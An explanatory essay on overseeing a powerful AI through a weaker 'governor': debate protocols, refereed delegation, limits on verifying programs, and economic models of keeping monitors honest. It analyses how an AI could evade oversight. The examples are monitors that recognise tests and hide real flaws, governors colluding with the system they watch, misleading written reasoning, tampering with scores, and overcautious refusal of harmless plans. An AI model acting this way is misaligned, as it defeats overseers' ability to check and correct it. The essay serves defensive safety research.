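In what Irving and colleagues call debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, and each tries to win. Debate is one form of scalable oversight, the general term for methods that let a weaker judge supervise a stronger system.

In one of their examples, somebody asks where to go on holiday and the first system answers Alaska. The judge doesn't know whether a better place exists. The second system proposes Bali, which the judge prefers. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only one line of argument, in which each side has chosen its best reply, rather than a full list of destinations and their merits.

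To make this precise, let H be a judge that runs in polynomial time, q the question, and x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on the statements that the debaters make in turn. The first debater can force a win if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

The first debater can win if there is an opening statement such that, whatever the opponent replies, there is a further statement, and so on, after which the judge says yes. A debate of one statement covers the problems in NP, and each further statement extends the range of problems covered. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE. This means that for any problem in that class, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play gives the right answer. The proof takes two lines because complexity theorists already knew that every PSPACE problem can be written as a formula that alternates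 "there is" and "for every" in this way.

Counting primes shows how debate works. The first debater, Alice, states how many primes there are below some enormous number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which half. She splits that half in the same way, and they continue until a single number is left. The judge only has to add, subtract and test that one number for primality.

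The theorem depends on optimal play. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy and don't expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem guarantees that a winning honest strategy exists, but not that training will find one. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning.

### A dispute over a trillion steps

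The same halving trick can settle disputes about ordinary computer programs. Suppose two AI systems each simulate the electricity grid through a winter, a calculation of 2⁴⁰ steps (about 1.1 trillion). One reports that the grid holds and the other reports a blackout in January. A person checking one step a second would need about 35,000 years to repeat the calculation. The refereed delegation protocol in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) would settle the dispute in 40 rounds.

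1. Both systems run the same program from the same starting data. They therefore agree about the state of the calculation at the start and disagree about it at the end.
2. The judge asks each for its state at the halfway point. If the answers match, the two systems parted ways later, so the judge drops the first half. If the answers differ, they had already parted ways, so the judge drops the second half.
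3. The judge does the same with the remaining stretch, again and again, until it contains one step.
4. The systems now agree on the state before that step and disagree on the state after it. The judge carries out the step and sees which of them got it wrong.

One such dispute might run as follows.

| Round | Point the judge asks about | Answers | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 549,755,813,888 | same | 549,755,813,888 |
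| 2 | 824,633,720,832 | different | 274,877,906,944 |
| 3 | 687,194,767,360 | different | 137,438,953,472 |
| 20 | … | … | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | … | … | 1,024 |
| 40 | … | … | 1 |

A calculation a million times longer would add only 20 rounds, so the judge can be vastly slower than the systems it questions.

The state of a large simulation may fill many gigabytes, so the systems instead send a fingerprint, a short string that a hash function computes from the state. With a good hash function, it is practically impossible to find two different states with the same fingerprint. Sending the fingerprint therefore commits each system to its state, and it cannot later claim a different one. At the end, the judge needs only the few pieces of data that the disputed step uses and a short proof that they belong to the fingerprinted state.

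*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge can settle some debates by reading very little. In one example, the debate is about a calculation by a circuit of s simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge has to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits. For 2⁴⁰ gates that is 43 bits, with 40 to identify the gate and three for its output and two inputs. Alice still has to write down about a trillion values, and the general theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

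Refereed delegation needs at least one system that is honest and has run the program correctly. With a larger pool, the judge can compare the systems two at a time. *VerSum* (van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich) notes that this gives the right result even if all but one of them conspire. But *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) explains that if none is honest, the judge accepts a wrong answer. If their answers differ, the judge exposes all but one system and accepts the answer of the one that remains. If they all give the same wrong answer, as copies of one model may well do, there is no dispute and the judge never asks a question. The protocol therefore doesn't protect against such shared mistakes, known as correlated errors.

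The task also has to be deterministic, meaning that the same program and data always give the same result. Neural network training often isn't, because computers round numbers, and rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, whereas 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Different chips add numbers in different orders, so two systems can follow the same training procedure correctly and produce different networks. Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order, which made training and running a small language model about 60% slower on one type of chip. Their protocol finds the training step at which two companies' results diverge, then the single operation within that step. The judge can repeat that operation with about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. A cryptographic proof that the work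 was correct would need no second company, but producing it takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work itself. With refereed delegation, an auditor checking how a governor was trained could have a second company repeat the training.

Finally, the two systems must agree on what counts as a step. If only one of them models the effect of ice on power lines, both may run their own programs correctly and still reach different conclusions. The judge would then have to decide whether ice matters, and halving the calculation doesn't help with that.

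### Flaws that neither side can find

In refereed delegation, the honest system always knows which half to dispute because it has run the same calculation. In an open debate, it may know the right answer for reasons unrelated to the argument it has to refute. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that, when people debated physics questions, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the mistake. They named this the obfuscated arguments problem.

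Suppose two debaters are given a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. Both know from a fast test that the number has factors, but not what they are. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, divides the candidates up to the number's square root into two ranges, and says that neither contains a factor. One of these statements must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) notes that nobody knows a polynomial-time method for that. The honest debater therefore has to guess which range contains a factor. The dishonest debater then splits that range in two, and the honest debater has to guess again. The chance of guessing right 40 times in a row is about one in a trillion.

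Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain why the fast test is reliable. The physics arguments worried them more, since they looked just like honest ones. In their recipe for such an argument, the debater picks a related claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then argues that this claim supports the answer. After repeating this many times, the debater is either defending something true or has collected many plausible falsehoods to build on.

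If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, checking 100 of them at random finds the flaw 10% of the time, and a 95% chance requires checking 950. An honest argument of the same length, facing an opponent who insists that there is a flaw somewhere, would look the same to the judge in almost every check, so a judge who distrusted every long argument that might hide a flaw would distrust honest ones too. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when the honest debater's computing power is limited, a judge can essentially trust only what that debater would have the resources to verify, which is much less than PSPACE.

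### Protocols that get around hidden flaws

In response, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed doubly-efficient debate in 2023. One system writes out its complete reasoning, the other names a step it considers wrong, and people judge only that step. The honest side needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

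Because people disagree, the debater also estimates how they would judge each step. In a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, the debater might estimate that three quarters of people would find a particular study flawed. If the opponent objects, a panel rates the study, and the debater wins if the result is close enough to three quarters. The number of ratings needed doesn't grow with the length of the task, but it can still be large. With the constants in the 2023 protocol, the disputed step would need about 20 million ratings, even if errors of judgement affect the final answer no more than proportionally. A practical version would have to use a much rougher estimate.

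The main assumption is that the debater can write out the whole argument in steps that people can judge. An AI might reach a conclusion quickly using its own concepts, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument people could follow may be far too long for it to produce.

Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, drops this requirement. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how probable each one is. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there until a person judges the last subclaim. She earns more points the further off his estimate was. Suppose she has hidden one falsehood among ten subclaims and neither of them knows where it is. Bob gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one she picks, his estimate is probably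 off by only ten percentage points. If she tries again one level down, it is probably off by only about one point, so hiding the flaw earns her almost nothing.

An honest Alice can win only if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims can't overturn the conclusion. If no stable argument exists, the judge rejects the claim, even if it is true. An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem that three of the authors later corrected. Each round can also include only a few subclaims, because Bob's workload grows too fast as their number increases.

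*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improves on prover-estimator debate, in which honesty is the best strategy only on average over many questions. In the newer protocol, it is the best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does. Suppose Alice argues that a modelling assumption is sound because most published papers, two thirds of them, support it. If most actually do not, she has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as support. Bob checks one paper at random from the two thirds she named, so he has at least a (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4 chance of catching her. If she instead names 50 papers out of 99, a single bad one overturns her majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The protocol lets him object that such an argument is too sensitive, and Alice then loses.

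If every claim rests on 99 others and the debate goes five levels deep, the full argument has about 9.5 billion parts. With a 1/4 chance at each level, one run catches a lie with probability at least 1/1,024, so 5,000 runs catch it with more than 99% probability. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do better by more than a constant factor.

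The restriction to stable arguments is reasonable for weighing scientific evidence but fits safety arguments poorly. A plan of 1,000 switching operations is safe only if every operation is safe, so one error overturns the conclusion. An ordinary debate works well if the critic can identify the dangerous operation, but otherwise somebody has to check all 1,000.

The theory also requires an opponent nearly as capable as the system it challenges. In the proof for prover-estimator debate, Bob can use Alice's abilities at every stage as he works out his probabilities. Debate allows the judge to be weak, but the governance layer still needs a second system that is about as strong as the central system and has a reason to oppose it.

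### Questions that have no steps to check

Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning from knowledge gained by learning patterns in data. An experienced grid operator may look at a weather map and be 90% sure that a certain power line will fail, without having an argument that a newcomer could follow. A superintelligence might know a great deal this way. Debate can test the reasons it gives for a conclusion, but it may believe the conclusion for other reasons.

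A governor can check the central system's predictions by waiting to see how often they are right. A good record of forecasting the next day's electricity demand would justify trusting the system's next forecast of demand. It would be much weaker evidence that the system can predict a rare event or the effects of a plan that nobody has tried, and waiting doesn't help if the plan can't be undone. Debate also depends on evidence that the judge can inspect. Irving and colleagues remark that two systems can't usefully argue about how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin.

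People ultimately have to settle questions of value, such as how many power cuts are acceptable in exchange for cheaper electricity, and the theorems treat their judgement as correct by definition. If people consistently favour optimistic claims, the winning strategy is to make such claims. In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate still works when judges are wrong about some of the questions put to them.

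### Why no program can recognise every harmful program

Debate checks one claim at a time. A more ambitious governor would examine the central system's program before running it and predict whether it will ever do harm. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no procedure can make this prediction correctly for every possible program.

Their proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can answer it in every case. If one could, somebody could write a second program that used the first to predict its own behavior and then did the opposite. The second program would run forever if the prediction was "stops" and stop if it was "runs forever", so the prediction would be wrong either way.

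The argument about harm goes as follows.

1. Suppose a program called Harm always finishes and correctly reports whether running a program R on data D would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can't affect anyone, and then does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful part only if T stops. It therefore harms people if T stops on I, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
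4. Harm's verdict on HaltHarm would then reveal whether T stops. Since this works for every T and I, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So Harm can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to a superintelligence by assuming that it can run any program, that it may receive any data from the world, and that it can take at least one harmful action. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every property of what programs do, except properties that all programs have or that none have.

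The theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs, but people can still verify particular ones. Alfonseca and colleagues compare containment to the "busy beaver" problem of finding the most marks a program of a given size can leave before it stops. No general method solves it, and their 2016 draft noted that about 40 programs with only five internal states were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every five-state case with a computer-checked proof. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge argues more generally that the theorem does not preclude practical work on safety.

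Rice's theorem also covers only what a program does, not how it is written. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the example of a program having at most 100 internal states, which anyone can check by counting them. The theorem doesn't affect an enforcement layer either, because the layer checks only permissions and fixed limits.

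The theorem also doesn't apply to a program that must stop after a fixed number of steps, since a checker could in principle run it to the end on every possible input, though there may be far too many inputs to try. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof by Agarwal that verifying a property over all inputs is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even for simple neural networks without loops.

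In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose building AI from operations already proved safe, with a guarantee that it always stops, instead of inspecting arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues had rejected such restrictions because, they argued, a machine that is to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change must be fully general and take in the state of the whole world. But the theorem leaves open McCann's option of restricting what a machine can do rather than what it can compute.

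### Refusing whatever the governor cannot verify

Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as blocking harmful programs and allowing all others. Their theorem doesn't apply to a governor that may also block harmless programs, so such a governor can refuse whatever it can't verify. In the extreme case it refuses everything, which prevents all harm from the central system's actions but makes that system useless.

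Less extreme governors must also reject some harmless programs. A checker can detect any harm of the HaltHarm kind by simulating the program for long enough. Suppose a mechanical rulebook never certified a harmful program and eventually certified every harmless one. The checker could then run the simulation while searching for a certificate, and would always find out whether the program was harmful. The theorem rules out such a procedure, so any mechanical rulebook that never certifies a harmful program must leave some harmless ones uncertified. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), which builds on the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, takes its title from this limit.

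*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) constructs a program that runs a copy of the governor to evaluate itself and misbehaves only if the governor approves it. A governor that never approves a bad program has to withhold approval, so the program behaves well. A person who trusts the governor can work out that the program will behave well, but the governor can't certify it. In a version that involves chance, the program provably stops with at least 99% probability, but a well-calibrated governor always abstains.

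Such programs are contrived, and the theorems don't show how much ordinary work a cautious governor would refuse, which depends on how much it can verify. Suppose the central system proposes 1,000 plans, of which 10 are harmful, and the governor can verify 700 of the 990 harmless ones. If it approves only those 700, it refuses all 10 harmful plans and 290 harmless ones. As with the guardrail of Bengio and colleagues, the refused plans would tend to be the unfamiliar ones that make the system most useful. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, whose 2026 study is also among the evidence in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, see a similar conflict in today's agents, where fixed policies either let through attacks that manipulate the context or block legitimate requests.

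Refusing commands can also be dangerous. When a storm brings down two power lines, the others may overload within minutes, and a governor that rejects every unfamiliar command could cause the blackout it was meant to prevent. The rule works only if there is a safe fallback when nothing is approved, and somebody has to verify that fallback too.

The central system could reduce the losses by proposing things that are easier to check. It could put a time limit on a program that might otherwise run forever, or keep more spare capacity in a switching plan so that the plan stays safe even if its forecasts are wrong. Programs would be slower and electricity more expensive, but the company would get the work done. Advice that rests on learned judgement can't always be made easier to check. A governor that followed the rule strictly would have to refuse such advice, however good it was, and if it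 made an exception, it would be trusting the central system on something it hadn't checked.

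## Results from economics on keeping a monitor honest

Debate theorems assume that the judge always wants the right answer, but economists who study monitoring don't assume this of a monitor. In their models, a monitor may be able to find the truth but not bother to look, or may look and then lie because of a bribe, fear or concern for its reputation. Human governors fail in all these ways, and an AI governor with goals of its own might too.

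### Rules and the temptation to break them

In the lecture that described the regress of guardians, Hurwicz also explained why well-designed rules aren't enough. Economists often treat an institution as a game and look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. Hurwicz disagreed with those who conclude that such an equilibrium enforces itself, because it accounts only for legal strategies, the moves that the rules allow. People play a larger "true game" that includes illegal moves, and a rule holds only if breaking it is less attractive than keeping it. A governance protocol might make honest review the best strategy for a reviewer who can only approve, warn or block, and still fail because the reviewer can also alter the log.

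Hurwicz saw several ways to end the regress in which every guardian needs another guardian. Some enforcement needs no guardian, like the spikes in a car park that slash the tyres of anyone leaving by the wrong exit. The enforcement layer of a governed AI is a device of this kind. A chain of guardians can also end with someone who follows the rules out of conviction and has enough power or standing to make lower-level guardians follow them too. Hurwicz called such people "intervenors".

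Elections can turn a chain of monitors into a circle. If supervisors tolerate police corruption, the voters whom the police are meant to protect can remove those supervisors. Three guards can form a smaller circle in which the first guards the treasure and checks the third, the third checks the second, and the second checks the first. Ambition can also give officials a reason to expose corruption. Hurwicz described an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, until senior judicial officials ran a sting operation that also advanced their careers.

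These examples show only that the regress can end. The circle works only if each guard's watching keeps the next one honest, and three guards could instead agree to split the treasure. Voters have to notice that something is wrong. Hurwicz called the evidence "casual empiricism" and gave Prohibition in the United States as an example of a law that nobody managed to enforce.

### A test whose answer the owner already knows

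Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, worked out what rewards would keep a monitor honest. Suppose Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to count the till each night and report whether it matches the bills. Only Bob knows whether he has counted. If Ann pays a bonus for either report, Bob will make that report without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but no reason to count either.

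In Rahman's solution, Ann occasionally and secretly takes money from the till herself. She pays Bob on those nights only if he reports a mismatch, and on all other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage.

The formal version has an owner, a worker and a monitor. With probability μ, the owner secretly tells the worker to work, and otherwise to shirk. The monitor doesn't know which instruction the worker received, but can find out what the worker did by making an effort that costs 1. The monitor earns 1/μ for reporting work when the owner asked for work, 1/(1 − μ) for reporting shirking when the owner asked for shirking, and nothing if the report doesn't match the instruction. With μ = 0.9, a matching report of work earns about 1.11 and a matching report of shirking earns 10.

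| The owner's secret instruction | Pay for reporting "work" | Pay for reporting "shirking" |
|---|---|---|
| Work (90% of the time) | 1.11 | 0 |
| Shirk (10% of the time) | 0 | 10 |

A monitor who looks is always right and expects to earn 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2. A monitor who rests saves effort worth 1 and expects to earn another 1, either by always reporting "work" (0.9 × 1.11) or by always reporting "shirking" (0.1 × 10). The total is again 2, so the monitor is indifferent between looking and resting. If the owner multiplies both payments by 1.5, looking yields 3 and resting yields 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. Any factor k above 1 makes looking the better choice, because 2k is then greater than 1 + k.

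The monitor doesn't have to look every time. If the owner asks for a check with probability σ, a worker who was told to work earns 1/σ when the monitor checks and reports work. With one check in five, the payment is 5, which averages 1 and just covers the worker's effort. Again, a slightly larger payment makes working strictly better.

The worker gets nothing done during a test, because they have been told to shirk. The owner can test less often only by paying the monitor more for each test the monitor catches: 10 if one case in ten is a test, 100 if it is one in a hundred, and 1,000 if it is one in a thousand. An owner who can pay at most 100 must therefore test at least one case in a hundred.

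Under this contract, the monitor earns nothing for reporting real misconduct, meaning shirking that the owner didn't arrange. The monitor reports it anyway because it looks just like a test. With the payments above, reporting shirking is worthwhile whenever there is more than a 10% chance that the owner arranged it. Since a tenth of all cases are tests, the chance that a given instance of shirking was arranged is above 10% unless every worker disobeys.

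Contracts like this are common. Rahman notes that the US Transportation Security Administration superimposes images of bombs on the screens of airport baggage inspectors, and that police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether the officers would turn them in. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, workers check some images whose quality the client already knows.

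Rahman also proved a general result that ends the regress. If a monitor's departure from instructions would change the reports in some situation the owner can arrange, the owner can test for it and punish it. Otherwise, the reports still expose a worker who shirks, so nobody needs to watch for the departure. The owner may not need watching either. For the case of two workers, Rahman designed payments among the workers and the monitor that always add up to zero, so the owner spends nothing and cannot save money by lying about the results. An owner with other interests, such as a company that wants its AI to pass inspection, could still have a reason to lie.

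A serious weakness of the contract is that the worker must keep the owner's instruction secret from the monitor. If the worker reveals it, the monitor can give the right answer without looking, the worker can shirk every day, and both still collect full pay. Rahman found a variant in which the worker gains nothing by revealing the instruction truthfully, but with only one worker, the monitor can still pay for the information. With two workers, the owner can design payments that prevent this.

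### When the monitor and the worker collude

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes collusion as secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of others. In a governance layer, a governor and the system it watches could collude against the people who rely on the governor. Tirole argued in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) that such coalitions can greatly reduce supervisors' effort and the flow of information within an organisation.

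Preventing a bribe can be expensive. If an honest report would cost a worker 100, the worker will pay up to 100 for silence, so the owner has to offer the monitor more than that for the report. But Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, found that in a model with an owner, a supervisor and an agent, collusion costs the owner nothing extra if the supervisor reports "hard" information, meaning evidence that can be verified. This favours governors that hand over evidence, like the certificates in the design of Dalrymple and colleagues, but a governor's opinion that a plan is unwise rarely comes with such evidence.

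Drexler, who proposed splitting superintelligence into separate services, thinks designers can prevent collusion among AI systems. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* lists conditions that make collusion easier: few participants, similar histories and goals, free communication, repeated decisions that everyone can observe, and a scheme that still works if some refuse to join. Designers can reverse each of these conditions by using many different critics, giving them opposing goals, limiting who can send messages to whom, and having fixed models answer each question without memory of earlier ones. If ten critics each have an independent 20% chance of exposing a deceptive plan, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

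The standard objection is that systems much smarter than their designers would see that they all gain by cooperating, and would find a way to do so. They might not even need to communicate if each could predict what the others would do. Drexler's conditions do not rule this out, but systems with opposing goals may have little to gain from one another, and a critic that answers one question and keeps no memory can't later claim a reward it was promised. The argument that collusion can be prevented is weaker for a governance layer that runs for years, because the same few governors would deal with the same central system repeatedly.

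Pricing experiments give some idea of which differences between models weaken collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models set prices in a simulated market. The models could see their own sales and profits but not how demand worked. Two models told to maximise long-run profit settled on prices 22% above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10% when one model pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival's prices. With three sellers, prices were 36% above the competitive level, but with five they were only 3% above it.

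A difference in model size had almost no effect on collusion. A model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour) and one with 14 billion kept prices 21% above the competitive level, with the larger one leading and the smaller one following. Neither model was assigned to monitor the other, so this isn't a test of governors, but it gives a reason to doubt that a capability gap alone would keep a governor and a central system from colluding.

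Warnings may not help much either. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports experiments in which telling agents that someone would monitor their behaviour or written reasoning generally reduced collusion only slightly. In one case, an agent whose instructions hinted at collusion colluded significantly more after learning that its reasoning would be monitored, although its reasoning looked no more suspicious.

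### Threats against the monitor

A worker can also silence a monitor with threats. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models an official who may be corrupt, a monitor who sees any corruption, and a principal who can investigate. If the principal investigates only after a complaint, the official can infer from any investigation that the monitor complained. The official can then threaten severe retaliation if an investigation occurs. The monitor keeps quiet, so there is no investigation and the official never has to carry out the threat.

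The paper's remedy is to investigate some officials about whom nobody has complained. This gives the monitor plausible deniability, and an official who threatens revenge will sometimes have to carry out the threat against a monitor who kept quiet. The numbers behind one of the paper's diagrams illustrate this.

1. Corruption gains the official 5, and an investigation costs a corrupt official 10. If the monitor speaks up, a 50% chance of investigation is therefore enough to make corruption not worthwhile.
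2. Suppose the principal also investigates 5.2% of the time when there is no complaint. To silence the monitor, the official has to threaten harm of about 4.3.
3. Each unit of harm costs the official 20 to inflict, so carrying out the threat costs about 87.
4. A corrupt official who has silenced the monitor still faces an investigation 5.2% of the time and then pays 10 + 87 = 97. The average cost is about 5, which cancels the gain from corruption.

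So a principal can respond too strongly to complaints. Always investigating after a complaint and never without one would be ideal if the monitor always told the truth, but here it would ensure silence. The principal also can't take silence as a sign that the official is honest. Chassang and Padró i Miquel mention eBay, where buyers and sellers could retaliate against bad reviews and 99.1% of feedback was positive. They recommend investigating more often without complaints until monitors start to complain, and then raising the rates of investigation with and without complaints in proportion. If complaints then fall, corruption has fallen too, at least in the basic model, where monitors never want an honest official investigated.

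The human governors of a powerful AI could face threats of this kind from the company that runs it or, in principle, from the AI itself. An AI governor would be vulnerable to them if the central system could influence its evaluation, retraining or supply of computing power. A developer could apply the remedy by pausing and inspecting the central system at random times as well as after warnings. Randomly pausing a system that controls an electricity grid would be disruptive, however, and the method assumes that inspections find misconduct. If the central system can hide what it has done, it has little to lose from being inspected.

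### Monitors who work for their reputation

Auditors and rating agencies also have reason to be careful because they lose customers after a public failure. Marinovic and Szydlowski (2018), in *Monitor Reputation and Transparency*, found that this incentive works only for monitors with middling reputations. In their model, some monitors catch all manipulation by managers, and others catch it only if they make an effort. Managers don't know which kind they face. If they think the monitor is the reliable kind with probability x, and expect the other kind to make effort a, the amount of manipulation that is best for them is (1 − x)(1 − a).

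Suppose a monitor of the other kind makes no effort. If its reputation is x = 0.5, managers manipulate at half the maximum level, and if it is x = 0.9, they manipulate at a tenth of it. The more trusted monitor is therefore a fifth as likely to be caught out by a scandal, so it can stop looking with less risk. A monitor with a very poor reputation has too little to gain from repairing it. When effort is moderately burdensome, monitors work only if their reputation is neither very good nor very poor.

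Transparency can weaken a monitor's incentives, depending on when information is released. Inspectors in Los Angeles make restaurants post their hygiene results at once, while the US audit regulator keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret for a year and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems. According to Marinovic and Szydlowski, revealing a monitor's true quality immediately or after a fixed delay destroys its incentive to protect its reputation. Revealing bad news about monitors with low reputations, and good news about those with high reputations, at random times can help. In the version published in 2023, they add that noisy information can work too.

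In their model, the regulator learns the monitor's quality at no cost, but learning this is the hardest part when the monitor is an AI. The model fits companies that sell governors better than it fits the governors themselves. Still, the danger of a good record applies to both. After years without an accident, a grid company would have little reason to pay for careful checks of its governor, and without them it would be hard to tell whether the governor had nothing to report or had stopped monitoring.

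A worker may also misbehave early to discourage the monitor from investing in detection. In a companion paper, *Monitoring with career concerns*, Marinovic and Szydlowski show that unpunished misconduct reveals the monitor to be ineffective, and the monitor then stops investing in the ability to detect it. Term limits weaken the worker's incentive to misbehave early, while monitors who serve for a long time accept bribes to hide evidence.

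Individual reputations can also weaken mutual supervision. Since 2017, audit reports in the United States have had to name the partner in charge. *What's in a Name?* argues that this gives partners more reason to do their own audits well but less reason to check one another. Scoring each AI governor separately might likewise undermine the kind of circle Hurwicz described, in which monitors check one another.

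### What could serve as an AI's pay

All these results assume a monitor who wants something that others can grant or withhold. Developers train AI models with numerical rewards, and Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) treat these rewards like wages in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*. Their theory requires only that a model behave consistently, as if it were pursuing something. They don't assume that this is exactly what its training rewarded, since training produces preferences that nobody fully understands.

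In this theory, rewards are free and have no upper limit. If that is right, using an AI governor removes the main practical limit on Rahman's contract. Paying a reward of 1,000 for catching the one planted flaw in a thousand cases would bankrupt Ann, but a developer can give an AI that reward for free.

Bergemann and colleagues also show how a weak governor could steer a stronger system. Suppose only the central system can work out how much spare capacity the grid needs tomorrow, and it prefers 20 megawatts less than the right amount. Its dissatisfaction, in points, is the square of the distance in megawatts from the amount it prefers. A reward of 40 points per megawatt moves its choice up by exactly 20 megawatts, to the right amount. The governor has to know the system's bias but not the right answer. The governor may also have an unknown bias of its own. They prove that a designer can offer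 the governor a menu of reward schemes, and the one the governor likes best will make the central system do what people want.

This is the most encouraging result in the economic literature for anyone facing a large capability gap, but it relies on two strong assumptions. It assumes that the central system's bias is a single number and that the governor can observe it, for example by reading the system's written reasoning. A superintelligence that wanted to hide its bias might write misleading reasoning.

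In the same framework, a model can hide an ability but can't fake one it lacks. If more capable models are less biased, a designer can use tests to decide how much freedom to give each model. If more capable models are more biased, testing has no benefit in the paper's example, and the best policy is to give every model the same limited permissions.

It is also unclear whether a reward works like a wage. During training, a reward changes the model's parameters whether or not the model pursues reward. After training, a promise of reward influences the model only if it has learned to pursue reward. For such a model, tampering with the scoring, which is one of Hurwicz's illegal strategies, might be easier than earning a high score.

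Developers also have to choose what to reward. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat distinguishes between observing the consequences of an expert's decision and observing the decision itself. An expert whose decisions are visible has a reason to ignore useful private information and do what people expect of a capable expert. If developers rewarded a governor for verdicts that looked sensible to them, it could learn to suppress the unexpected warnings that make it worth having.

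### Tests that a governor can recognise

Bob knows that Ann tests him, but not when. An AI governor might know when it is being tested, since some models can tell. This would have the same effect on Rahman's contract as the worker revealing the instruction, because the governor could report a flaw in every test and approve everything else without looking. It would also have a reason to hide real flaws, since in the example with μ = 0.9, it would earn 1.11 for approving a case that isn't a test and nothing for reporting a flaw that the owner didn't plant.

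The owner could change the contract to reward any flaw that turns out to be real, but someone would have to be able to confirm the flaw. The owner could also make tests harder to spot by slightly altering genuine plans, or by reusing old plans whose flaws came to light later. Such tests cover only the kinds of flaw that people can invent or have already found. Rahman's general result assumes that the owner can arrange every situation that matters, but a superintelligent system's most dangerous plans would be ones that no tester had imagined. *Governing AI Agents* similarly points out that people who hire an expert because they lack a skill are, for the same reason, less able to monitor the expert.

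In Rahman's contract, the worker shirks to test the monitor, so an owner could likewise ask the central system to write flawed plans for the tests. The flaws could be as subtle as any the system would introduce on its own. But the system would know which plans were tests, and could make their flaws easy to catch while saving its subtlest methods for other plans.

Rewards also can't make a monitor more capable. In Rahman's example, a monitor who looks always learns the truth. Suppose instead that the governor is so much weaker than the central system that a careful look reveals a flaw only one time in ten. Keeping the governor willing to look then takes ten times the original payments, 11.1 and 100 instead of 1.11 and 10. If rewards are free, the larger payments are no obstacle, and the governor will look carefully every time and report honestly, but it will still miss 90% of the flaws.

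### When both are copies of one model

Using the same model as governor and central system would close the capability gap, but it would bring back most of the conditions that favour collusion. The two copies would share a history and probably their goals. Neither could guess a random instruction that the owner had given the other, but the central system could hint at its own instruction in the wording of a plan, and the governor, as a copy, would be well placed to notice. If both pursued the same outcome in the world, rewarding one for exposing the other might also have little effect.

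Adding critics also helps less when they are copies of one model. If ten critics each have a 20% chance of exposing a deceptive plan, the chance that at least one does so is 89% if they act independently, but only 20% if they always make the same choice. Schemes that compare reports have the same problem. In theory, an owner can keep two well-informed monitors honest by punishing both when their reports differ, because if one tells the truth, the other does best to tell it too. But they also escape punishment if they both tell the same lie, and copies of one model could settle on the same lie, or make the same honest mistake, without communicating.

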